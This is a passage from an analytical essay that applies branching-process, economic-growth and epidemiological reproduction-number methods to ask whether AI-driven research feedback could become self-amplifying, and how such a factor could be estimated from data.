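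Harris's model is a sound answer to the two-variable objection, but it assumes away many of the complications of AI research. Its AIs don't communicate, and they don't change their design strategy in response to each other or to people. Harris also rules out merging codebases, so every program has a single parent. He proves theorems about this simplified world but doesn't test them on data.

### One laboratory or the whole field

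In the same discussion, Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about what the system includes. Christiano expected that at some point AI would make humans and AI together twice as good at further AI progress, and perhaps twice as good again after another six months, and again three months after that. Yudkowsky asked whether this meant the entire field, including the journal editors who approve papers. Christiano replied that he meant overall output, including the effect of any bottlenecks that arise in practice. He accepted that his prediction would be wrong if a human gatekeeper held back that output.

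The boundary determines which events count as offspring and which come from an external source. If it encloses only the AI systems, every human insight comes from outside, like a stray neutron. Burtsev draws it around the whole process of research and development, which may include human researchers. An idea from a rival's paper is external if the boundary encloses one company, but counts as offspring if it encloses the whole field. Widening the boundary can never lower the factor, because it adds offspring and removes none. The widest boundary would include chip makers and the customers whose spending buys more chips, which a later section covers.

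An example with two laboratories shows how much this matters. Suppose each improvement in one laboratory causes, on average, 0.7 further improvements in the same laboratory and 0.4 in the other. Each laboratory alone is subcritical. Suppose also that the process starts with 100 improvements, all in laboratory A.

| Generation | Laboratory A | Laboratory B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
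| 1 | 70 | 40 | 110 |
| 2 | 65 | 56 | 121 |
| 3 | 68 | 65 | 133 |

The total grows by a factor of 1.1 each time. The pair is supercritical although neither laboratory is.

In general, the averages go into a matrix, K. The entry in row i and column j is the average number of events in laboratory i that one event in laboratory j directly causes. Multiplying K by the current list of events gives the next generation. Some lists keep their proportions when multiplied by K and change only in size, by a factor that is an eigenvalue of K. In this example, a list with equal numbers in both laboratories does this, with an eigenvalue of 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. The other eigenvalue is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, so the imbalance between A and B is multiplied by 0.3 each generation, falling from 100 to 30 to 9.

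Over time the mix settles into the proportions given by the largest eigenvalue's eigenvector, and everything then grows or shrinks by that eigenvalue each generation. The largest eigenvalue therefore replaces m. If every laboratory can eventually influence every other, all chains die out when it is at or below one (apart from trivial exceptions), and some can go on for ever when it is above one.

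Two laboratories that are each subcritical alone form a supercritical pair if the product of their cross effects is larger than the product of their shortfalls from one. Here the products are 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the pair is supercritical. Because the cross effects are multiplied, improvements have to flow both ways. If A publishes everything and B publishes nothing, the product is zero and the pair stays subcritical, however much B learns from A.

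Whether the 0.4 is partly double counting depends on what counts as an event. If the events are ideas, laboratory B copying a trick that A has already found shouldn't count. If they are gains in each laboratory's own efficiency, the copy counts, because B's research has become faster. The same matrix can also separate kinds of event, such as human insights and small AI-written speed-ups.

Burtsev derives the same structure from his continuous model. Each entry in his matrix is the boost that a small gain at one actor gives to research at another, or at itself, divided by the rate at which research gets harder for the actor receiving the boost. He shows that when improvements spread without delay, small gains die away if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is below one and grow if it is above one. The network can therefore be supercritical even when every actor is subcritical on its own.

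He then simulates three illustrative networks. He sets two thresholds on his capability scale, which he labels artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning capability well beyond that. They are 50 and 80 per cent of the way from today's systems to the limit of the current research paradigm. He measures research effort relative to a baseline of one.

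| Network | Factors within each actor | Transfer between actors | Research effort | Feedback delay (years) | Years to AGI | Years to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | leader at 1.00, two others below one | weak | 1.0 | 0.3 | 10.4 | 16.5 |
| Open ecosystem | all three below one | strong | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.8 | 12.6 |
| Global competition | all blocs below one | uneven, largest eigenvalue about 1.15 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 13.4 |

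His starting scenario, with a single actor, reaches AGI in 12.9 years and ASI in 24.7. Global competition reaches AGI first, helped by the extra effort, but the open ecosystem goes from AGI to ASI fastest, in 2.8 years compared with 6.1 for the closed laboratories.

The open network has less research effort and a longer delay than the closed one. Both should slow it down, so its lead must come from the matrix. But Burtsev chose the entries of that matrix, and he is explicit that none of the strategic parameters is an estimate, so the dates mean very little. The mechanism is a mathematical result and doesn't depend on the dates. It implies that a company that measured its own loop perfectly and found 0.7 still couldn't say whether the field was above one. To find out, someone would have to measure how much each laboratory's improvements speed up the others, which Burtsev lists among the quantities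 that researchers still need to estimate.

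## Telling a multiplication factor from a returns exponent

The multiplication factor and the returns exponent both have a threshold at one, and people often confuse them. With a multiplication factor m of 1.1, a chain grows by 10 per cent per generation, which is ordinary exponential growth, like compound interest. The returns exponent, which economists use, describes how the speed of progress depends on the level a technology has already reached. If the speed rises as the level to the power 1.1, the percentage growth rate itself climbs as the technology improves, and progress eventually outpaces any exponential curve. At exactly one, a chain stays the same size, while a technology grows exponentially.

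### The growth equation

The returns exponent comes from a model of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Earlier models assumed that each researcher adds a fixed percentage to the world's stock of ideas. Jones (1998) explained in *Growth* that a growing population should then make growth accelerate, which the twentieth-century record contradicts. His 1995 model instead allows ideas to become harder to find.

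For AI, the stock of ideas becomes algorithmic efficiency, A, and research effort is L. The equation is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

The left side is the speed at which efficiency improves, and δ is a constant for how productive researchers are. The parallel-effort exponent λ is at most one, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. The fishing-out effect β is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

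g = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

With β = 0.5 and a team of fixed size, each doubling of efficiency lowers its growth rate by 29 per cent. The older assumption is β = 0, under which the same team raises efficiency by the same percentage every year.

The next step is to let AI do the research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes the amount of AI labour as L = C × A, where C is the compute that a company devotes to research, so labour rises in proportion to efficiency. Substituting this into the equation gives

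dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1 − β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If compute is fixed, the factors multiplying A are constant, so the rate at which efficiency improves depends only on the current efficiency, A. The exponent on A is the returns exponent, φ = 1 + λ − β. The 1 represents growth in proportion to current efficiency, λ adds the effect of having more AI researchers, and β subtracts the effect of ideas becoming harder to find.

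The value of φ determines how efficiency grows over time. At φ = 0 efficiency rises in a straight line, at 0.5 it rises as the square of time, and at 1 it grows exponentially. Above 1 it grows faster than any exponential and, if the model is taken literally, reaches infinity in a finite time. A later section covers whether anything could follow such a curve.

The substitution makes two assumptions. The first is that efficiency in training an AI can stand in for efficiency in running it. Cunningham and colleagues define A by the compute needed for training, but L = C × A depends on the compute needed to run copies. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, judged that both efficiencies had been doubling roughly every six months, so treating them as one number was reasonable for the years they studied. The second assumption is that compute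 stays fixed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that compute is likely to keep growing, which makes the model conservative in that respect.

Ord adds that an equation about efficiency describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. He thinks nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion in intelligence.

### Two numbers that pass one together

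The condition φ > 1 means 1 + λ − β > 1, or λ > β. If β is positive, dividing by it gives λ/β > 1, and λ/β is the returns ratio, r. So φ exceeds one exactly when r does, but they are different quantities, as the table shows.

| λ | β | Returns exponent φ | Returns ratio r | Time for each doubling of efficiency, compared with the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 7 per cent shorter |
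| 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.01 | 1.2 | 0.7 per cent shorter |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | the same |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 15 per cent longer |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 87 per cent longer |

The first two rows have the same r but accelerate at very different rates, because φ − 1 equals β × (r − 1). The value of r alone determines whether progress speeds up, but a modeller also needs λ or β to know how sharply. The last column uses the same rule as the simulation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The rule multiplies each doubling time by 2^(λ(1/r − 1)), which equals 2^(β − λ), to get the next one.

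Papers use the same letters for different quantities, so readers need to check the definitions before comparing results. Jones (1998) uses φ for the power of A before AI joins the research, which is 1 − β. Ord uses r for the returns exponent, 1 + λ − β, while Forethought and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* use r for λ/β. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses φ for β. Its default φ for software is 0.32 and its default λ is 0.4, which give a returns ratio of 1.25 and a returns exponent of 1.08. A reader who mistook its φ for the returns exponent would wrongly conclude that progress must slow down.

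### Why the ratio is also a multiplication factor

Suppose human researchers do all the work and their effort stays constant at L. The growth equation then implies that, once efficiency A is far above its starting level, A^β is proportional to L^λ times the elapsed time. If effort had been twice as large throughout, A^β would be 2^λ times as large at any given date, so A would be 2^(λ/β) = 2^r times as large. Doubling effort therefore yields r doublings of efficiency.

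Forethought notes that if a field doubles its workforce overnight, its technology doesn't immediately double. Forethought therefore defines r in terms of cumulative effort, where 200 people working for a year count as twice the effort of 100 people working for the same time.

Suppose each doubling of research effort yields r doublings of efficiency. When AI does the research, those r doublings of efficiency are also r doublings of effort, which yield r² more doublings of efficiency, then r³, and so on. Each round has r times as many doublings as the last, so r is a multiplication factor where the events being counted are proportional gains.

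If r is below one, the total number of doublings is 1/(1 − r), the same formula that gives the number of events in a subcritical chain. For example, if a company doubles the compute it devotes to research and r = 0.75, effort doubles four times in all, including the first, and ends up 16 times what it would have been.

The growth equation confirms this and doesn't require counting rounds. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, A rises as the cube of compute. Doubling compute therefore multiplies efficiency by 8 and effort, which is compute times efficiency, by 16.

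A pile with m = 1 has the same number of neutrons in every generation, while a research process with r = 1 has the same number of efficiency doublings in every round, so its efficiency grows exponentially. With r = 1.2, one doubling leads to 1.2 more, then 1.44, then 1.73. The number of doublings per round grows exponentially, so efficiency grows faster than an exponential. The neutron level therefore corresponds to the pace of proportional progress in AI research. The capability of the systems is the running total of that progress, and a pile has no important counterpart to it except perhaps the heat it has given off.

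While people still do the research, efficiency grows at r times the rate of research effort. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, from the research institute Epoch AI, describes the conventional test based on this relationship, in which an explosion is possible if the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research inputs behind it. The test assumes that AI researchers will contribute to progress in the same way as the human researchers in the historical data.

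### Burtsev's threshold

Burtsev reaches a threshold at one by a different route, from the behaviour of a small push. On his logarithmic scale of capability, x, he writes the speed of progress as

dx/dt = baseline speed × f(x) × e^Φ(x)

The function f falls as x rises because improvements become harder to find, and its proportional rate of decline is the hardening, σ. The last factor, Φ, is the help that AI gives to research, and the rate at which it rises with x is the realised gain. Burtsev splits the realised gain into a × χ, where a is how much a better AI could speed up research if nothing got in the way, and χ is the fraction of that help that reaches the next system after testing, integration and deployment.

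Suppose something pushes capability slightly above its expected path. Hardening slows progress in proportion to σ, and AI's help speeds it up in proportion to a × χ. Burtsev's recursive reproduction number is the ratio of the second effect to the first, a × χ/σ. The push grows if this ratio is above the threshold of one and fades if it is below. Burtsev also includes a delay before the help arrives, which affects how fast a push grows but not the threshold.

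The growth equation takes this form if capability, x, is the natural logarithm of A. The growth rate is then δ × C^λ × e^(−βx) × e^(λx). Hardening is the β in the first exponential and realised gain is the λ in the second, so Burtsev's number is λ/β, which is r.

One useful addition in Burtsev's version is the fraction χ, the share of the potential gain that reaches the next system. A potential gain a of 0.6 divided by a hardening of 0.5 gives a multiplication factor of 1.2 if nothing is lost. If a quarter of the gain is lost, the factor falls to 0.9, which is below 1, so the same AI no longer has a self-amplifying effect. Burtsev notes that a process with many human reviewers can have a high χ if they assess AI-written work efficiently, while a fully autonomous process can have a low χ if most of its output fails evaluation.

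The baseline speed also cancels. Burtsev's simplest model multiplies both hardening and feedback by the baseline speed, so more staff, money or compute speed up progress without moving the threshold. The same happens in the growth equation, where neither δ nor C appears in λ/β. Burtsev's result depends on χ staying the same, but a larger budget could plausibly relieve some of the bottlenecks that lower it.

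### A product of three responses

In the growth equation, 10 per cent more efficiency gives exactly 10 per cent more AI labour, and AI does all the research. Neither assumption is likely to hold in a real laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues relax both by describing each link in the loop with an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by one per cent.

They start with the total response of the speed of improvement, dA/dt, to efficiency. One part of it is direct, and in the growth equation this part is 1 − β. The other goes round the loop, since higher efficiency makes AI more capable and more capable AI adds to research effort, which speeds up improvement. Its size is λ multiplied by the response of effort to capability and by the response of capability to efficiency. Progress accelerates on its own if the two parts together exceed one:

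(1 − β) + λ × (effort's response) × (capability's response) > 1

Subtracting 1 − β from both sides and dividing by β gives the form that they use with data:

(λ/β) × (effort's response) × (capability's response) > 1

The left side is the loop strength. If both responses equal one, the loop strength reduces to r, and the left side of the earlier inequality reduces to φ. If r is 1.2, but one per cent more capability adds only 0.7 per cent to research effort and one per cent more efficiency adds only 0.9 per cent to capability, the loop strength is 0.76. A returns ratio above one therefore does not guarantee a loop strength above one when people or experiments remain important inputs.

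The product of the two responses, unlike the responses themselves, doesn't depend on how capability is scored. If a laboratory squared its capability scores, the response of capability to efficiency would double and the response of effort to capability would halve, so the product would stay the same. But a modeller who takes the two responses from studies that score capability on different scales will get a meaningless number.

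This condition concerns only the capability that helps AI research. Cunningham and colleagues separate it from the broad capability that matters to the rest of the economy, and show that algorithmic progress could accelerate without broad capability accelerating. AI might become very good at tuning training code, where results are quick to check, but remain mediocre at work whose results take longer to check. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) instead widens the loop to include several research sectors and the money that higher output brings in for research. Growth in this model becomes explosive when the combined loops overcome diminishing returns.

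### Research below the threshold keeps advancing

A pile with m = 0.75 and no neutron source has fewer than a quarter of its neutrons left after five generations, but research with a returns ratio of 0.75 behaves very differently. The table is calculated from the growth equation, with AI doing all the work on fixed compute and λ = 0.6 throughout. Efficiency starts at 1 and initially grows at 100 per cent a year, compounded continuously.

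| Years | r = 0.75 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 9.3 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | 1,024 |

In the subcritical column, efficiency is 32 times its starting level after five years and would be about 3,100 times that level after twenty, but the growth rate falls to 50 per cent a year at year five and 20 per cent at year twenty. In the supercritical column, the growth rate has doubled to 200 per cent a year by year five.

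Unlike a neutron, an improvement stays in use after it has had its effect. "Subcritical" in research therefore means that the follow-on effects of an extra push add up to a finite total, and that the growth rate declines without outside help.

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, gives a case where the decline is steeper. He was criticising the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had modelled the speed at which an AI's intelligence rises as the effort put into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", its resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially, which corresponds to a returns exponent of φ = 1. Benthall let recalcitrance rise in proportion too, which made the speed of improvement constant (φ = 0). He took the exponential case to be the intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues would put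 that case exactly on the boundary, because its growth rate doesn't rise, so the two papers use different thresholds for much the same worry.

A growing source keeps a subcritical chain growing, and in Jones's model a growing population does the same for ideas. If the number of researchers rises by 4 per cent a year and r is 0.5, ideas grow by 2 per cent a year for as long as that growth continues. With a constant number of researchers, exponential growth can't last. If AI does the research, growing compute takes the place of growing population, and efficiency grows at r/(1 − r) times the growth rate of compute. If r is 0.75, efficiency grows three times as fast as compute.

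### A worked error: steady growth and k

Yudkowsky conflated the two thresholds in 2013. In the argument for his "combustion" case, which he loosely attributed to Hanson, he wrote that the world economy had grown roughly exponentially for decades, "implying a metaphorical k roughly equal to one".

One reader tried and failed to confirm this, treating k as the multiplication factor in a pile, where each round of investment returns k times as much as the last and capability is the sum of the returns. With k = 1 the returns are equal, so capability grows linearly. No constant k gives growth faster than exponential, so "neither below nor above" couldn't identify k = 1. The reader also noticed that money in the bank seemed to have a larger k, around 1.02, than Fermi's pile, which would make a savings account more explosive than the pile.

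The reader's arithmetic is right, and the sentence is wrong if k is the multiplication factor, as it is in a nuclear pile. The sentence makes sense if k is the returns ratio r, because growth is slower than exponential when r is below one and faster than exponential when r is above one.

A simpler answer to the savings account puzzle is that a multiplication factor applies to one generation, and generations differ in length. At 2 per cent a year, savings take about 35 years to double, while the neutron level in Fermi's pile doubled in a minute or two. Calculating a multiplication factor from a growth rate therefore also requires the generation interval.

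Even on the charitable reading, steady growth doesn't show that r is close to one. The number of researchers has risen over the same decades, and in Jones's model a rising number of researchers produces steady exponential growth for any r below one. Inferring r from the economy's growth requires dividing that growth by the growth in research effort.

### Pushing on the stock

Yudkowsky had earlier proposed a more direct test of whether a feedback loop is strong. In his blog post *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a friend who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, spends the $500, and believes he has discovered compound interest. The test is to imagine that the friend unexpectedly receives another $10,000 and see how his earning rate changes. If he invests half of any extra money he gets, the rate rises, and the loop from wealth to earnings is strong. If he buys $100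 of bonds a year regardless, the rate barely changes.

He then applied the test to the chip maker Intel, whose engineers already used computers to design better computers. He imagined giving them machines from ten years in the future, sealed so that the engineers could use them but not study them. He guessed that chips would take 17 months to double in power instead of 18. By that guess, a roughly hundredfold improvement in computers would speed up research by about 6 per cent, which is a very weak loop. A commenter replied that nobody could design modern chips on ten-year-old computers. Yudkowsky answered that Intel could link many of the old ones together, at a small cost for a company of its size.

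For contrast, he imagined that the engineers were software running on the chips they designed. Chips six doublings ahead would make them think, and therefore improve chips, 64 times as fast.

The test is a good way to separate a loop from ordinary growth because it doesn't depend on how fast progress already is. But in the chip examples it measures only one of the two quantities that the threshold depends on. Yudkowsky gave the engineers better machines but held their knowledge constant, so the remaining ideas were no harder to find than before. The examples therefore include the gain from better tools (λ in the growth equation) but not the increasing difficulty of finding ideas (β).

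The omission matters in the software engineer example. Yudkowsky assumed that chip speed doubles after every 18 months of the engineers' own time, however advanced the chips already are. This means β = 0 and λ = 1, so φ is 2 and growth is far faster than exponential. If β were 1 instead, the same faster chips would still speed up the engineers' thinking 64 times, but φ would be 1 and growth would be only exponential.

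Hanson objected in the comments that growth factors can reinforce one another in a loop without accelerating growth, and that the model omitted things that even the simplest growth models include. Yudkowsky agreed that a loop with poor returns could be slower than the process it replaced. Hanson's point about loops is mathematically correct, because a strong response to better tools is compatible with any value of r.

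A complete test would raise the whole level of the technology, including the ideas that researchers had already used up, and see whether the technology's percentage growth rate rose or fell. Nobody can run that experiment on AI research. The alternative, which Burtsev argues for, is to estimate the gain from better AI and the rate of hardening separately, over several generations of systems.

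## Estimating a multiplication factor from a growth rate

Early in an outbreak, health authorities usually have a daily count of new cases but little idea of who infected whom. Similarly, a chart of AI progress shows growth but not its cause. Epidemiologists can estimate the multiplication factor, m, from the growth rate, g, if they also know the generation interval, the time between an event and the events it causes.

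The growth rate and the average interval aren't enough to determine m. Researchers once estimated that hepatitis C infections were growing at a rate of 0.096 a year, with about 20 years on average between one infection and the next. From these figures, one common formula gives an m of 2.9 and another gives 6.8. Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, explained that the results differ because each formula assumes a different spread of intervals around the average.

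### The relation between growth and m

Let b(t) be the number of new infections per day at time t, and let n(a) be the average number of people per day whom someone infects a days after catching the disease. Every new infection has an earlier infector, so adding up the contributions of everyone who caught the disease in the past gives today's total. This is the renewal equation:

b(t) = ∫ b(t − a) × n(a) da

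Adding up n(a) over all values of a gives the average number of people whom one case infects, which is m. So n(a) equals m × w(a), where w(a) is the distribution of generation intervals. If the count has been growing exponentially, the number of infections a days ago was b(t) × e^(−ga). Substituting both into the equation and dividing by b(t) gives

1 = m × ∫ e^(−ga) × w(a) da

In words, 1/m is the average of e^(−ga) over all the generation intervals. Later papers call this the Wallinga–Lipsitch equation.

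If every interval has length T, the average is e^(−gT), so m = e^(gT), and the count multiplies by m once per interval. If the intervals follow an exponential distribution with mean T, the average is 1/(1 + gT), so m = 1 + gT. The second case describes a disease in which people are equally infectious every day until they recover and have the same chance of recovering each day.

In a growing epidemic, a fixed interval gives the largest m of any distribution with the same average. If infections grow at 0.5 per day and every interval lasts two days, m is 2.72. If half the intervals last one day and half last three, an m of 2.41 produces the same growth, because the early infections speed up growth more than the late ones slow it down.

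The growth rate g and the average interval T are therefore enough to show that m is above one and no higher than e^(gT). If nothing enters the chain from outside, growth alone proves that m is above one, and the interval is needed only to work out how far above. Most of the difficulty in applying this to AI comes from the assumption that nothing enters from outside.

### Influenza in 1918

Wallinga and Lipsitch applied their method to the 1918 influenza pandemic. In 45 American cities, the median initial growth rate was 0.20 per day, so cases doubled about every three and a half days. They took the intervals from a much later study of Japanese households, which recorded how long after the first family member the others developed symptoms. They left out people who fell ill on the same day as the first, who had probably caught the virus elsewhere, and people who fell ill so late that someone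 else in the house had probably infected them. The remaining intervals averaged 2.85 days, with a standard deviation of 0.93 days.

| Assumption about the intervals | m |
|---|---|
| Exponential distribution | 1.57 |
| A delay before people become infectious, then an infectious period, both of random length | 1.65 |
| The intervals actually observed in the households | 1.73 |
| Every interval exactly 2.85 days | 1.77 |

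The choice matters little here because the intervals don't vary much compared with the doubling time. Wallinga and Lipsitch calculated that the fixed-interval formula is less than 5 per cent too high when the intervals' standard deviation is below 46 per cent of the doubling time, and here it is about 27 per cent. Using intervals from modern Japan for American cities in 1918 is probably a larger source of error, since published averages for influenza differ.

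### The same method applied to AI

Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, which is an exponential growth rate of about 1.10 per year. Nobody has measured the generation interval, which is the time an improvement takes to lead to better research. Burtsev sets it at half a year in his main scenarios because that seems plausible. The table applies the two simple formulas to a range of generation intervals.

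| Average interval | m if every interval is the same | m if intervals follow an exponential distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| 3 months | 1.32 | 1.27 |
| 6 months | 1.73 | 1.55 |
| 12 months | 3.00 | 2.10 |

Every entry is above one, but this does not establish that AI research has already passed the threshold, because the calculation has two faults that a better estimate of the interval would not fix.

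The smaller fault is the unit the calculation uses. It counts equal-sized steps in efficiency, and the number of those per year does triple. Equal percentage gains suit AI research better, and a technology that triples every year makes the same number of them each year. The number of events per year is then constant, so g is zero and m is exactly one whatever the interval.

The more serious fault is that the renewal equation attributes every event to an earlier event in the chain. AI research has large outside inputs, which have been growing as fast as efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If the returns ratio, r, is one, a threefold rise in research effort triples efficiency without any help from AI, so the chart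 could look the same even if the multiplication factor were zero.

Adding a source to the renewal equation shows how much this matters. Suppose outside inputs directly cause a share s of all events, and that the source and the chain have settled into growing at the same rate. The chain then causes only the remaining 1 − s, and for a fixed interval

m = (1 − s) × e^(gT)

With the number of events tripling every year and a six-month interval, m is 1.73 if outside inputs cause no events. It falls to one if they cause 42 per cent of events, and to 0.17 if they cause 90 per cent. When the number of events is steady, g is zero and m is 1 − s, the result for a subcritical chain with a constant source. If events are counted as percentage gains, steady progress with any outside contribution therefore implies that m is below one.

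This is why, as Burtsev points out, fast growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a factor above one. In one of his illustrative scenarios, the factor never reaches one, yet feedback shortens the time until AI far exceeds human ability from 96 years to 74. Conversely, a chain with a factor of 1.02 and a six-month interval grows by only 4 per cent a year.

His claim that growth isn't sufficient to show that m is above one is true of AI because AI research receives outside inputs. It would be false for an epidemic in a sealed town, where any sustained growth in cases means that m is above one. For AI, growth in the effects of a single extra push, with outside inputs held constant, would prove that m is above one.

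### Imported cases

Epidemiologists made a similar mistake in 2009, when a new strain of H1N1 influenza reached New Zealand. The first cases were students returning from Mexico, and infected travellers kept arriving. An early study estimated m from the growth in cases among people who had not been abroad. *Early Estimation of the Reproduction Number in the Presence of Imported Cases* (Roberts and Nishiura, 2011) repeated that calculation with better dates and got a range of 1.76 to 2.15. When it included the travellers as possible infectors, the estimate fell to 1.25 (range 1.07 to 1.47).

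The early study left out the travellers because nobody in New Zealand had infected them. But some of them infected New Zealanders, and the study attributed those infections to local people. The correction is to count imported cases as possible parents but never as offspring.

The estimate also depends on how many people an imported case infects. Suppose one generation has 60 local and 40 imported cases, and the next has 75 new local cases.

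| Infections caused by an imported case, compared with a local one | m for local cases |
|---|---|
| None (imports left out) | 1.25 |
| A fifth as many | 1.10 |
| The same number | 0.75 |
| Twice as many | 0.54 |

This problem occurs in real epidemic data. *EpiRegress*, a study of COVID-19 in New South Wales, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan, found that the average imported case caused only 0.02 to 0.10 local infections. In periods with many imported cases, older methods gave a factor below one if they treated imported and local cases alike, and above one if they left the imported cases out. In AI the opposite may be true. If a human insight leads to more further progress than a typical AI-made speed-up, treating the two alike makes the estimated factor for AI-made improvements too high.

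A rougher method is available when nobody has recorded which cases came from outside. *Predicting increases in COVID-19 incidence to identify locations for targeted testing*, a study of counties in West Virginia, predicted each day's local cases from the previous days and used any large excess over the prediction to estimate the number of imported cases. A modeller could treat a jump in AI progress after a company opens a new data centre in the same way. But the method can't detect outside inputs that grow smoothly, as AI companies' inputs mostly have.

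### Tracing who caused what

The better way is to trace the source of each case. Cauchemez, Epperson and colleagues (2013), in *Using Routine Surveillance Data to Estimate the Epidemic Potential of Emerging Zoonoses*, did this for influenza viruses that people catch from pigs. In a subcritical chain fed from outside, the source directly causes a share 1 − m of all cases, so m is one minus the share of cases caught from pigs. This method doesn't require the growth rate, the interval or a full count, as long as every case is equally likely to be detected.

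One of these viruses, H3N2v, caused 12 confirmed human cases in the United States in 2011 and 307 in the first nine months of 2012. A growth rate calculated from those totals would have been alarming, but most of the people had been at agricultural fairs, where they could catch the virus from pigs. Using data through 2011, Cauchemez and colleagues found that pigs had infected the first detected person in three of six clusters, which puts m at about 0.5. With only six clusters, the uncertainty was wide, and under some assumptions about detection they couldn't rule out a value above one.

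They also warned that big clusters are easier to find. If m is 0.7 and surveillance detects 1 per cent of cases, the average cluster has 3.3 cases but the average detected cluster has 18.3. AI researchers who picked famous improvements and counted the improvements that followed would make the same error, because improvements usually become famous for what they led to.

The equivalent for AI would be to record, for each improvement, whether it came from earlier AI-made improvements or from outside. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produces. But knowing who produced an advance is a poor guide to what caused it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, that the amount of code its engineers merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. A count of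 lines doesn't show whether a person would have written the same code a week later, or whether the code sped up later research.

A deeper problem is that a gain can have more than one cause. If a gain needed both an AI-written algorithm and a larger cluster of chips, removing either one would have eliminated it, so the whole gain could be credited to each. Each viral infection has a single source, so the share of cases caught from pigs has a clear meaning. But the share of gains that come from AI depends on a rule for dividing credit, and one reasonable rule could put m above one while another puts it below.

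A randomised trial avoids the need to divide credit for progress between better AI and added staff or compute. A company could give its newest model to a random selection of research teams, leave the others with the previous model, and compare how quickly the two groups find further gains with the same staff and compute. In surveys, technical workers report that AI makes them 1.4 to 4 times as productive, but this is an estimate of the effect of using AI at all. The multiplication factor depends on the effect of making the AI slightly better, which is why Cunningham and colleagues want a trial of this kind.

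Such a trial still wouldn't give m directly because, like Yudkowsky's test on Intel's engineers, it measures the gain from better tools but not how much harder the next ideas are to find. It may also understate the gain if the teams share code, since one group's improvements will help the other. To learn about the outside inputs, Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and compute or, much more cheaply, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

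### Other ways the estimate goes wrong

If outside growth is driving progress, progress slows soon after hiring and chip purchases slow.

People often measure the interval by starting from a recent case and looking for its infector. *Estimation in emerging epidemics* (Britton and Scalia Tomba, 2019) shows that during growth this makes intervals look too short, because there are many more recent infectors than old ones, so the estimate of m is too low. AI researchers would make the same error if they asked their colleagues which earlier improvements had helped them. If efficiency tripled every year and the true intervals were exponentially distributed with a mean of six months, they would observe a mean of 3.9 months and estimate m at 1.35 instead of 1.55. Following a set of older improvements forward would give longer intervals and reveal the error.

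Intervals can also change. Roberts and Nishiura found that in New Zealand, the people who passed on the virus in the first two weeks had mostly caught it very recently, so using the long-run average interval of 2.7 days helped make the early estimate of m too high. In AI research, faster coding and testing could shorten the interval permanently. If m stays at 1.32 while the interval falls from six months to three, growth rises from 73 to 200 per cent a year. A modeller who still assumed six months would wrongly conclude that m had risen to 1.73. The sign of a shorter interval would be that improvements arrive sooner but each one leads to no more of them than before.

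A change in what people count can look like a change in growth. New Zealand stopped confirming every influenza case on 22 June 2009, so Roberts and Nishiura ended their data on that date. Measures of AI progress are less stable than case counts. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year for pretraining (the main stage of training) at small scale to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. With a six-month interval, these give m values of 1.22 and 3.16. Researchers can check whether a change of measure has affected the growth rate by calculating the old and new measures for the same period and seeing whether they agree.

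Part of the measured progress may also be due to outside growth in compute. Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as the gain in capability that growth in training compute doesn't explain, so any error in the compute figures carries over into the estimate. Some algorithms also help much more in large training runs. Pretraining efficiency has improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale, compared with 1.5-fold at small scale, and a company that stopped buying more compute might lose some of that extra improvement.

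A short series of counts can give a misleading estimate of m even when the counts are accurate. Japan's first H1N1 outbreak grew by 0.37 per day from 5 to 17 May 2009, and an early estimate from that month put m between 2.0 and 2.6. From 29 May to 14 July growth was only 0.08 per day, and Nishiura, Chowell and colleagues (2010), in *Pros and cons of estimating the reproduction number from early epidemic growth*, put m between 1.21 and 1.35. The first outbreak was concentrated in a few high schools, where students have far more contact with each other than most people do, so its growth rate was a poor guide to the rest of the country. Nishiura and colleagues recognized the problem because the estimate depended so heavily on the dates used.

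The May estimate covered only about five generation intervals. Most records of AI-assisted research are about as short, since five generations take two and a half years if the interval is six months. These records may also overrepresent coding, as the May estimate overrepresented schools, because AI was useful for writing and testing code before it was useful for choosing research directions. A factor measured on coding tasks could be well above the factor for research as a whole.

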